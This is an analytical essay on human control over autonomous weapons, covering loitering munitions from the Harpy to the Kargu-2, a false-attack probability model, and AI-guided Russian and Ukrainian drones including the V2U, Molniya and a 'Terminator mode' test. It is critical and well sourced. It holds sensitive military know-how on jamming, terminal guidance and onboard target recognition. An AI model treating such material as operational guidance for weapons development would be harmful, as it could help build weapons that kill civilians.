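Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal researcher, thought the debate paid too much attention to the person who fires a weapon. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she took part in military targeting courses, watched exercises and spoke to more than 50 practitioners.

She set out her main example in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on a blog run by the International Committee of the Red Cross. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. The pilot receives the coordinates, a description of the target and an estimate of the civilian harm, then flies into range. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

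The pilot of an ordinary crewed aircraft is thus uncomfortably similar to the person with the light bulb. But other people have already made the important decisions. In NATO's six-phase targeting process, political leaders approve broad sets of targets, and a commander turns the leaders' aims into military tasks. Staff then select, check and rank particular targets before anyone matches them to weapons. Ekelhof suggested that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. She concluded that control is distributed across many people, and that one should ask whether the military organisation as a whole has meaningful control over its critical decisions.

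This is a strong argument against any test based only on the operator. It is weaker against Roff and Moyes, who had already included design, training and accountability, and against Horowitz and Scharre, who accepted that one person may choose a target and another release the weapon.

Control shared among many people can also be too weak. According to Central Command's account of the second Patriot shootdown, several units only reinforced one another's mistake. The F-16 example is reassuring partly because someone chose that particular compound. If a weapon finds its own targets, the planners have approved only a type of target and an area, and adding planners does not change that. Ekelhof accepted that autonomous technology could cause an unacceptable loss of control, though she did not think it inevitable. She expected the technology to enter targeting first through intelligence work, where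 a definition that covers only weapons would miss it.

### Vague on purpose

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, a journal article that develops Ekelhof's argument, says that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

The inventors of the phrase "meaningful human control" deliberately left its meaning open. Roff and Moyes said that this would encourage discussion and agreement, and Article 36 later called the phrase a "placeholder". In CERL's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), Roff recalled that Moyes had privately described it as a "political concept" meant to bring governments to the negotiating table. It worked well for that purpose, becoming a major theme of the UN talks by May 2014. But governments could support the phrase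 without agreeing on which weapons it ruled out. Roff complained that after ten years many people still took it to mean physical control over the weapon, when she had meant the rules and processes by which people govern the weapon's use.

Some military lawyers doubted that "meaningful human control" added anything. One objection, in an analysis published by West Point's Modern War Institute, was that the law of war already requires commanders to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects. Moyes's best answer is that the law does not clearly limit how large or how long a single attack may be.

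Roff also thought that "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" meant much the same thing, because both place the legal duties on people, not weapons. Article 36 treated the terms as near equivalents in 2014, but by 2016 it preferred "meaningful" because "appropriate" depends on context. The level considered "appropriate" can fall as far as the circumstances seem to justify, while "meaningful" at least implies a minimum.

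"Judgment" and "control" also differ in meaning. Judgment can end when the weapon is launched, while control suggests that someone can still act on a change of mind. Someone who just presses a button when a light bulb comes on meets neither standard, as US officials acknowledged in 2018. The standards are more likely to conflict over a weapon like the Harpy, because careful judgment before launch could meet the Pentagon's standard even though the crew has no control afterwards.

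## Loitering munitions from Harpy to the war in Libya, 1990 to 2021

The Harpy's crew cannot control what it attacks after launch. Most later loitering munitions send video to an operator, who chooses the target and can call off the attack, so in that respect human control grew between the 1990s and the 2010s. But manufacturers also began designing munitions to attack vehicles and people, which are much harder to identify than radars, and some of the newer ones seem able to attack without the operator.

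### Launch first, choose later

A loitering munition can stay in the air and search, as a drone does, but it carries a warhead and destroys itself when it attacks, as a missile does. Before launch, the crew gives it a route and an area to search. It flies there, circles, and compares what its sensors pick up with a stored description of the target. Either the munition or an operator then chooses something to attack, and the munition dives. A homing missile may also search, but only briefly and over a small area. The crew can launch a loitering munition knowing what kind of target they want to hit, but not where it is or when the attack will happen.

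Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s, as air defences were becoming more sophisticated. It was designed to hit targets "that you know are there, but not exactly where", because the enemy could move them (Bode and Watts, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, 2023).

The crew programs the Harpy with the radio frequencies to look for. It has no camera. If its seeker detects a matching signal, the munition homes in on the source and dives. If the radar stops transmitting, the munition can break off the dive and resume circling. A radar crew can therefore save itself by switching off the radar, but while the radar is off it cannot guide missiles at aircraft, which may be all the attacker wanted.

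China, India, South Korea and Turkey acquired variants of the Harpy. In the early 2000s, IAI developed a data link that let an operator designate the weapon's targets from a distance. It is unclear whether any military has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

### Why radars seemed an acceptable target

Few people objected to the Harpy when it was new, and there were decent reasons not to. An air defence radar is a military object by nature. Bode and Watts make a similar point about armoured vehicles, which civilians are unlikely to use, and contrast them with bridges and people, whose status can change quickly. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target but looks much the same to a sensor. A radar also reveals itself by transmitting, so a fairly simple comparison of signals can largely distinguish military objects from civilian ones.

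The seeker detects the radar's signal but not what stands next to the antenna. That may not matter if the radar is in a barracks yard, but if it is beside a block of flats, the law requires someone to weigh the likely harm to the residents against the military gain. The crew could do so only before launch, when they did not know which street the radar would be in.

The problem may also get worse as such weapons spread. Jack MacDonald, whom Bode and Watts quote, argues that an opponent facing autonomous weapons does best to surround itself with "clutter". Radars and armoured vehicles are easy for machines to recognise, so their owners have a reason to hide them in towns.

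If the radar is switched off, the munition does not strike it and resumes its search. The next matching signal may come from a place with quite different surroundings, hours after the crew assessed the area. It may also come from a military radar that is not the enemy's. The US aircrew who fired on a Patriot battery in 2003 mistook its radar for an enemy one, even though they were present to look.

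The Harpy was easiest to justify when it searched briefly over a front line or a remote missile site for a type of radar that only the enemy used. Those conditions depended on how a commander used the weapon, and its seeker did not enforce them.

### Putting an operator back

IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and showed it at an Indian air show in 2009. It weighs 135 kilograms. Like the newer Harpy, it can fly for nine hours, but it adds a daylight and infrared camera and a two-way data link. The operator chooses the area where it waits and can move it during the flight, then inspects a target on video and orders the attack. If something changes during the dive, the operator can abort and attack again later with the same munition. IAI therefore describes the Harop as having a human in the loop, although SIPRI also listed a fully autonomous mode for it.

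The Switchblade 300, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition small enough for a soldier to carry in a backpack and launch from a tube. It flies for less than 20 minutes. Steve Gitlin, an AeroVironment executive, said in 2020 that the operator indicates what the camera should look at and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. Once the operator has designated a target, the munition follows it even if the target moves. American special operations forces reportedly used the Switchblade in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

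Being able to call off a dive is an advantage over a mortar, whose crew can do nothing after firing, but the operator has only seconds to do it. Suppose a munition dives from 500 metres at 50 metres per second, which takes ten seconds, and the video delay, the operator's reaction and the pull-up take four seconds in total. The operator can then call off the dive in time if a child runs into view during the first six seconds, but not later.

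Bode and Watts also point out that advertisements tend to show operators in calm, tidy surroundings. Soldiers who carry small munitions like the Switchblade are usually close to the fighting. Lisa Shay raised the same objection to armed ground robots in 2010, and it applies equally to loitering munitions. A Harop's operator can be much farther away and has hours to watch, so the two weapons may offer quite different amounts of control even though both have a human in the loop.

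### How often a search goes wrong

Searching for vehicles is harder than searching for radar signals, because the world is full of things that look roughly like a military vehicle. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, worked out the mathematics for munitions that search and attack by themselves, which American military laboratories were then developing. The average number of times that such a munition would wrongly accept something as a target is

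look-alikes per km² × area searched in km² × chance of accepting each one.

A look-alike is anything similar enough in size and shape to fool the software. With one look-alike in every five square kilometres, a search of 40 square kilometres and a 5 per cent chance of error each time, the result is

0.2 × 40 × 0.05 = 0.4.

This does not mean a 40 per cent chance of a wrong attack. The munition can attack only once, and the average includes searches in which it would have accepted two or more look-alikes if it could have carried on. If the look-alikes are scattered at random, the chance of a wrong attack is

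1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33 per cent.

That figure assumes there is no real target in the area, so the munition searches all of it. If there is one real target, equally likely to be anywhere, and the munition always recognises it, then it will often reach the real target before anything fools it. The chance of a wrong attack falls to

1 − (1 − e^(−0.4)) / 0.4 ≈ 18 per cent.

Bad intelligence therefore does more than waste a munition, because sending the weapon to a place the enemy has already left nearly doubles the risk to everything else there.

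Limits on time and area lower these figures. If the munition flies at 100 kilometres per hour and its sensor covers a strip 400 metres wide, it searches 40 square kilometres of new ground every hour.

| Time spent searching | Area searched | Average false acceptances | Chance of a wrong attack if no real target is there | Chance if one real target is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 km² | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
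| 30 minutes | 20 km² | 0.2 | 18% | 9% |
| 1 hour | 40 km² | 0.4 | 33% | 18% |
| 9 hours | 360 km² | 3.6 | 97% | 73% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A munition with a seemingly acceptable error rate will almost certainly attack the wrong thing if it searches long enough without finding a real target.

A munition that keeps circling the same 40 square kilometres will make new mistakes less often over time, because if it did not mistake a lorry for a target on the first pass, it probably won't on the second. Jacques expected errors over a single object to be correlated in this way, especially when munitions approach from the same direction. But other lorries will drive into the area, so a time limit still helps.

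The setting matters at least as much, so an error rate measured on a test range is a poor guide to the error rate in a town. Jacques compared looking for a Scud missile launcher in a desert with looking for a command van near a motorway junction. If the junction has ten times as many look-alikes, the average rises from 0.4 to 4, and the crew would have to shrink the search to four square kilometres to bring it back down.

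Jacques was concerned with wasted munitions rather than dead civilians, and earlier analyses had found that false attacks were the most important factor in whether such weapons succeeded. Militaries thus have their own reasons to limit how long and how widely these weapons search. The commercial trend has been toward longer, wider searches. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), written for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warns that newer weapons can operate over such wide areas that users may not know where or when an attack will happen.

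An operator who checks each target and rejects nine out of ten false ones would reduce the risk, cutting the average from 0.4 to 0.04. This is the best argument for the Harop's camera, provided that operators do catch most of the errors.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in 2016 and again in the six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh that began on 27 September 2020. By then it had an estimated 50 Harops and about 180 smaller loitering munitions of two other Israeli types.

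At first Azerbaijan seems to have used its loitering munitions mainly against radars and anti-aircraft missile launchers. Video from October 2020 suggests that a Harop destroyed a radar in an Armenian S-300 air defence system. Azerbaijan also reportedly turned old Antonov An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys and flew them towards the Armenian defences. Armenian crews revealed their positions when they switched on their radars to track the biplanes. According to the analyst Joël Postma, the Harops picked up the signals and dived into the radars.

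Postma describes what sounds like a Harpy attack, in which the signal leads the munition to its target. In IAI's description, an operator chooses the target on video. The Harop can attack either way, and both descriptions could be true if an operator watched while the munition homed in. The videos show what the Harop hit but not whether a person approved the target.

As the war went on, Azerbaijan used its loitering munitions against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died in the war, but nobody can say how many were killed by loitering munitions. Analysts who counted wrecked vehicles from photographs and video could not usually tell which loitering munition had hit them, and Azerbaijan was also using Turkish Bayraktar TB-2 drones, which fire missiles and return. Hikmet Hajiyev called the Harop "very effective", which is plausible,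 but he was an adviser to the Azerbaijani government and not a neutral source.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In Libya the dispute was about whether a loitering munition had attacked people with no operator involved. Turkey supported the Government of National Accord in Tripoli against forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, and supplied drones, air defences and advisers despite a UN arms embargo. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) has 548 pages, nearly all about smuggled weapons, ships, oil and money. A few sentences concern the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that can fly for 30 minutes and carry a small warhead.

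The panel wrote that during the offensive that began in March 2020, armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

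Hardly anyone noticed for more than two months, until news outlets around the world picked up the story around the beginning of June 2021. The American broadcaster NPR used a headline describing "a military drone with a mind of its own". The article itself, which the Californian station KPBS (2021) also published, was more careful and noted that the Kargu-2 could operate both autonomously and manually.

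The panel clearly believed that Kargu-2s had fought in Libya and that someone had set them up to attack without a radio link. But it did not identify a single autonomous attack by date, place or target. The word "or" in its account leaves open whether the drones or the munitions hit the convoys. It also did not attribute any deaths to the Kargu-2, as Al-Monitor (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out within weeks. The panel mentioned "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but grammatically the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

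The report also gives less evidence for the claim about programming than for its other findings. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya produced tracking data, a fuel receipt, photographs from on board and the testimony of three crew members to show that a cargo ship had carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli. For its account of the fighting, the panel drew on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analysis and social media, but it did not say which of them supports the claim about programming. The annex on the Kargu-2 is an infographic whose title describes the weapon as a loitering munition, not an autonomous one.

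Even if the panel was right about the missing radio link, several things could have happened:

- An operator typed in the coordinates of a known position, and the munition flew there and exploded. STM's promotional video from 2018 advertised this ability.
- An operator marked a vehicle on the video, the link dropped out, and terminal guidance completed the attack.
- The munition searched an area, picked out a vehicle or a person by itself, and attacked.

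The munition would have chosen the target only in the last case. The panel's word "find" fits that case best, but the phrase was coined to describe a capability, so it is weak evidence of what happened in a particular attack.

STM denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously in Libya, and its spokesperson called the information in the panel's account "speculative, unverified". Hakan Güleryüz, then the company's chief executive, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. Shephard Media, a defence trade publisher, reported the denial in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

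Before the controversy, however, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and called the Kargu an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone". Afterwards it dropped "autonomous" from the description and said autonomy was only for navigation. Bode and Watts think the company probably changed its language and not the machine. They are probably right, but this does not prove that the early brochures were accurate, because arms companies have an incentive to exaggerate autonomy when selling a weapon and to play it down under UN scrutiny.

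Güleryüz also conceded in his denial that the software did more than navigate, saying it helped to designate targets and to distinguish humans, animals and vehicles. If a munition can do that and also steer itself into a target, the required button press may be the main thing that keeps it from selecting its own targets. Outsiders cannot tell from wreckage whether the button press was necessary in a given attack. The munition's records or testimony from its crew might settle the question, but neither has become public.

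Libya therefore illustrates how difficult it would be to find out whether an autonomous weapon had killed someone. It is a poor candidate for the first proven killing by such a weapon, although people often cite it as the first.

### Twenty-four munitions

Bode and Watts tried to get beyond individual incidents by cataloguing 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 countries had acquired. They used brochures, government statements, press reports and social media, and this is what they found as of April 2023:

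| Feature | Munitions, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automatic or autonomous navigation | 24 |
| Advertised for use in towns and cities | 18 |
| Can carry a warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Advertised or described as having target-recognition software | At least 8 |

Manufacturers said most of the 24 had a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly let the operator call off an attack. The Australian company DefendTex said its munitions would never acquire and attack a target without a person's authorisation. But many of the 24 appeared to have what the two researchers call a "latent" ability to find and attack targets without further human involvement.

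They argue from this that loitering munitions have already reduced the quality of human control over individual attacks, and that militaries have come to accept the reduction without openly discussing it. Their catalogue supports part of this by showing that makers have moved towards munitions for use in towns and against people, and that whether an operator must approve an attack may often depend on the settings. But a brochure cannot show how much an operator knows when deciding to attack, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not tell which capabilities armies used. A munition with a camera, an approval step and a way to abort also gives people more control over each attack than the Harpy does.

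Their argument about area is open to a similar objection. They note that munitions in the sample for use against people or armour could reach between 5 and 50 kilometres, and worry that anything within that radius might become a target. A 50-kilometre radius encloses about 7,850 square kilometres, but the radius is how far the munition can travel, not how much ground it searches. Range adds little to the danger if an operator has to approve the target, but without that approval the area searched and the time allowed matter a great deal, as the calculation above suggests.

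The two researchers therefore wanted governments to preserve direct human assessment of each target, limit how long and how widely these weapons may search, and keep machine learning out of their targeting. They also wanted a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Preserving human assessment of each target would mostly hold manufacturers to what they already advertise. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a later policy brief that cites their work, similarly describes loitering munitions as usually operating with human approval but apparently able to do without it.

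In January 2023, the Associated Press quoted an AeroVironment official as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". By then, both sides in Ukraine had strong reasons to want munitions that kept working when jamming cut off the operator.

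## Drones and armed ground robots in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Unreliable radio links had hampered SWORDS and the Uran-9, and they were also the weak point of most drones in Ukraine. By 2026, drones were carrying out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande. Many were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. When jamming or a hill broke the link, most crashed or drifted off course.

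### Jamming and manpower

A pilot can lose the link even if nobody is jamming it, often near the end of the flight, because the drone has to come down to hit something. The formula for a ship's radar gives a rough idea of when. If the pilot's antenna is 4 metres up and the target is 20 kilometres away, contact over flat, bare ground ends when the drone drops below about 8 metres:

4.12 × (√4 + √8.1) ≈ 20 kilometres.

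Trees and buildings cut a drone's link to its pilot sooner. Crews can send up a second drone to relay the signal, or use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and cannot fly for as long, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Guidance software protects the attack from jamming without that weight. Jamming therefore did not force either army to give up human control at the end of an attack, but it made that control harder to keep.

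The other pressure was a shortage of people. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Bondar and Mande estimate that it takes three to six people to hit a target with one FPV drone. The team includes a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to decide on the attack. Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She found that the Ukrainian military's central aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat and send machines instead.

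Jamming and enemy attacks on pilots favour different machines. Software that finishes an attack after the drone loses its link to the pilot deals with jamming, but the pilot must still find the target. Only a drone that finds its own targets can operate without a pilot.

### After the pilot marks a target

An attack with terminal guidance usually goes like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the area and searches the video for a target. On some drones, software draws a box around anything it recognises.
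2. The pilot marks one object.
3. The software follows that object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it.
4. The link fails because of jamming or because the drone is too low.
5. The drone keeps following the object and hits it.

The pilot has chosen the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Ukrainian operators can override the software until the link fails, after which nobody can call off the attack.

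How much that matters depends on how far away the target was when the pilot marked it. Bondar reported in 2025 that the range of recognition software had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) covers 300 metres in 15 seconds, one kilometre in 50 seconds and two kilometres in 100 seconds. If the link fails just after the pilot marks the target, a person at a normal pace could walk 70 metres towards it during a one-kilometre approach. This risk is much smaller than that of a Harpy circling for hours, but it grows as the software improves, because a better lock lets the pilot hand over control earlier.

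Tracking software can follow a target without identifying it. Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, uses a tracker that looks for a moving object that stands out from its background. The tracker does not sort objects into tanks and lorries, according to CSIS's Russia study. If the pilot marked an ambulance by mistake, the drone would presumably follow it just as it would a tank. The pilot therefore has to judge whether the target is lawful by the time they mark it.

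More capable software creates a different problem, because a pilot can approve a target without seeing what it is. *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, quotes an admirer of the technology who says that you may not even see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. A pilot who waits until the drone is close enough to check the square is using the software as an aid to spotting targets. One who marks the square without seeing what is in it is closer to Article 36's example of a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Both pilots have approved the target, and the drone's records might look the same.

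### The claimed hit rates

Bondar's interviews are also the source of the best-known figures for the benefit of autonomous navigation, which includes the final approach to the target. It reportedly raised the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so crews could destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

The two claims fit together. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs on average 1/*p* drones for each success:

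- At 10 to 20 per cent, that is five to ten drones.
- At 70 to 80 per cent, it is 1.25 to 1.4 drones.

Bondar also describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which is correct only if the starting rate was 20 per cent. If it was 10 per cent, the gain would be seven- or eightfold.

These figures are plausible as a rough account of users' experience, but they do not come from a controlled comparison. Some of the people Bondar interviewed make such drones and want to sell them. The military began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million Ukraine built that year, and units may have saved them for better crews or easier targets. Success was also loosely defined, because Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. A hit rate also does not measure how often the pilot marked the wrong target.

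Russia has put simple terminal guidance on every mass-produced version of the Molniya. According to CSIS's Russia study, a basic Molniya costs about $300 and the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian loitering munition, costs about $50,000. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model and 400 Lancets. A Lancet operator said that he could switch on an AI function called "Ira" for the final approach and that it "takes over and does the job". But when the Lancet's maker publicised hits on fast Ukrainian naval drones, Ukrainian specialists studied the footage and thought a person had steered the weapon all the way.

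### The V2U

Well into 2025, Western analysts doubted that either side had drones that chose their own targets. In March, Bondar told Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. In June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that still needed an operator to identify a target.

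That same month, Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian drone it had seen mainly in the Sumy region. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*, the agency said the drone could select targets by itself, using a Chinese minicomputer with an American Nvidia processor. The V2U carries up to three kilograms of explosive and has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. It can fly low without satellite navigation, using a laser to measure its height.

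The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could at least sometimes have controlled them. According to CSIS's Russia study, those recovered in October and November had no communications equipment, so nobody could have steered or recalled them in flight.

This does not prove that the drones chose their own targets, because a missile flying to fixed coordinates does not need a radio either. The evidence that they did comes from their software. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a category and a confidence score. The CSIS study says the drone relies on contrast, shape and motion rather than categories, which is hard to reconcile with the use of YOLOv5. Either way, recognising a truck does not establish whose it is. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U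 autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* argues that armoured vehicles and howitzers should be easy to recognise, but that both armies use civilian vehicles near the front, and a drone could hardly identify those as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in.

CSIS cites an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS considers this evidence that the drones selected a target and made a decision as a group. But the V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, and Ukrainian intelligence said that a pilot could fly the V2U like an FPV drone, so an operator may have redirected the group. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that it inferred this from images.

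Bondar and Mande contradict themselves on how far Russia has got. They write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with its "fully autonomous" V2U. Later in the paper, they say Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The statements are partly compatible because the first sets a very demanding standard. It requires a drone that receives a goal, plans its own route, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike it. Under the Pentagon's definition, which the Harpy has met since the 1990s, a V2U that picked one lorry on a programmed route would be autonomous even if it could do none of the planning.

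The modem-free V2U probably meets it too. The evidence comes from recovered hardware and software, but Ukrainian specialists analyzed it, and Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. CSIS's Russia study is suitably cautious in saying that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is more detailed for an attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once close, it was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, from the types of object it had been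 trained to recognise.

The investigators had several reasons to think that no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. The onboard computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images it navigated by and the code showing what it was trained to attack. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* had cautioned that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed that a recovered Molniya contained the chip. Kramer's newspaper photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins, which cost a few hundred dollars each.

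Nvidia could identify the computer but could not confirm what it had decided. Officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary on an independent Russian news site, points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the article. The claim about the code depends on the word of Ukrainian officials, but they described what the code contained, which is much more than the UN panel offered on the Kargu-2 in Libya.

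The code could be checked only because Russia had left it unencrypted. Ukraine encrypts its own drone software to stop Russia from copying it. If Russia did the same, investigators would have far less evidence of how a drone chose its target.

The table compares the four kinds of drone by the decisions people and software make.

| Decision | FPV drone with a pilot throughout | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | V2U without a modem |
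|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to attack | People | People | People, who chose the petrol station | People, who programmed the route |
| Which object to hit | Pilot | Pilot, sometimes from the software's suggestions | Software, from types it had learnt | Software, according to CSIS |
| Steering at the end | Pilot | Software | Software | Software |
| Calling it off | Pilot, while the link works | Pilot, until the link fails | Nobody | Nobody |

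The Insider also reported that the drone in Zaporizhzhia failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded against a wall. Its software does not seem to have mistaken the victims for a target. People had already made the worst decision by sending it to a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials said Russia was aiming these drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. Requiring a pilot to approve each target would not have protected civilians from someone who meant to attack a petrol station, though a pilot who saw the wall might have steered away from it.

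Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. But CSIS's Russia study mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, so whether this case is the first probably depends on how much documentation one requires.

Kramer also reports the argument that a drone able to examine its target before striking may be safer than a shell or an unguided bomb. That depends on what the drone replaces. Software that can recognise a tank could save lives if an army would otherwise shell the whole street. But if the army would otherwise send an FPV drone with a pilot, the autonomous version removes the person who could still call off the strike.

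### Autumn 2026

Russia later used more of this technology. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, as saying in September that Russia was ahead. He also said that V2Us had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, and he thought Russia's long-range Shahed drones would eventually use AI to identify targets.

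Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that on 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that had an autonomous guidance system. Such systems can run on a Raspberry Pi (a hobbyist computer) or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Kryzhanivska cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. He believes Russia was using the city to test and adjust the drones' optical guidance. Daylight would help with that, though it also makes the drones easier to shoot down.

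These attacks show that some Russian drones no longer need satellites or a radio link to reach a city. Beskrestnov says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that Kyiv's two jamming zones stop Shaheds guided by satellite or radio, but autonomous ones still get through. However, a drone can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images and still hit a building that a person chose the day before. Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian designs can also find and select targets, but doesn't say whether the drones over Kyiv did so. In such reports, "autonomous" often means only that a drone navigates by itself, which raises far fewer questions about human control than selecting targets does.

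### Ukraine's rules and the "Terminator mode"

According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and its military says it follows the law of war. The rule evidently allows terminal guidance, so it presumably concerns choosing the target rather than steering towards it. In 2025, Bondar found that Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy or autonomous weapons, and that soldiers used "autonomous" for almost anything unmanned. But the officers she interviewed agreed that a person should decide on each attack, and they wanted to automate as much of the rest as possible.

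At least one Ukrainian test appears to have broken with this practice. In June 2026, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that about two years earlier Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters towards the front in a "Terminator mode", with instructions to destroy everything they found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Crews later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

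Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town in eastern Ukraine, and treats it as unconfirmed. That caution seems right, because the story comes from a manufacturer with drones to sell and nobody watched the attack as it happened. The area was heavily contested, so artillery or another drone could have killed the soldiers. But Kokhanovskyy was admitting to something that Ukraine's rules forbid, so he is less likely to have invented the whole test. If his account is true, Ukrainian drones killed people without an operator's approval a year before anyone published an analysis of the V2U.

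An order to destroy everything also leaves the problem of recognition unsolved. Such an order could be lawful only if everyone in the area was a fighter who was neither wounded nor surrendering, and the people who launched the drones could not have known that this would stay true for the whole flight.

Ukraine's government has since tested drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until the summer of 2026. Meduza notes that there had been no reports of deaths from those attacks. Earlier, as first deputy prime minister, Fedorov said that "we are trying to stimulate development of every stage of autonomy", according to *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted news report. It is unclear whether the rule on human approval exempts tests or whether officials don't apply it to them.

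Outside these tests, practice seems to follow the rule. Until the recent experiments, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks that an operator had begun. But some developers expect the rule to be dropped. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to change it, although the 64-drone interceptor battery he is building still needs a person at the last step. A developer named Denys told WhoWhatWhy that his system could already tell a truck from a tank or a decoy, and that drones would one day "take off and do the job on their own". If the software can already recognise the target and complete the attack, the rule may be the only reason a pilot is still involved.

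### Robots without infantry at Lyptsi

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, while the drones supported them. Bondar calls it the first fully unmanned operation and says it destroyed the Russian positions. The surviving robots then returned behind Ukrainian lines, so they did not hold the ground they had attacked.

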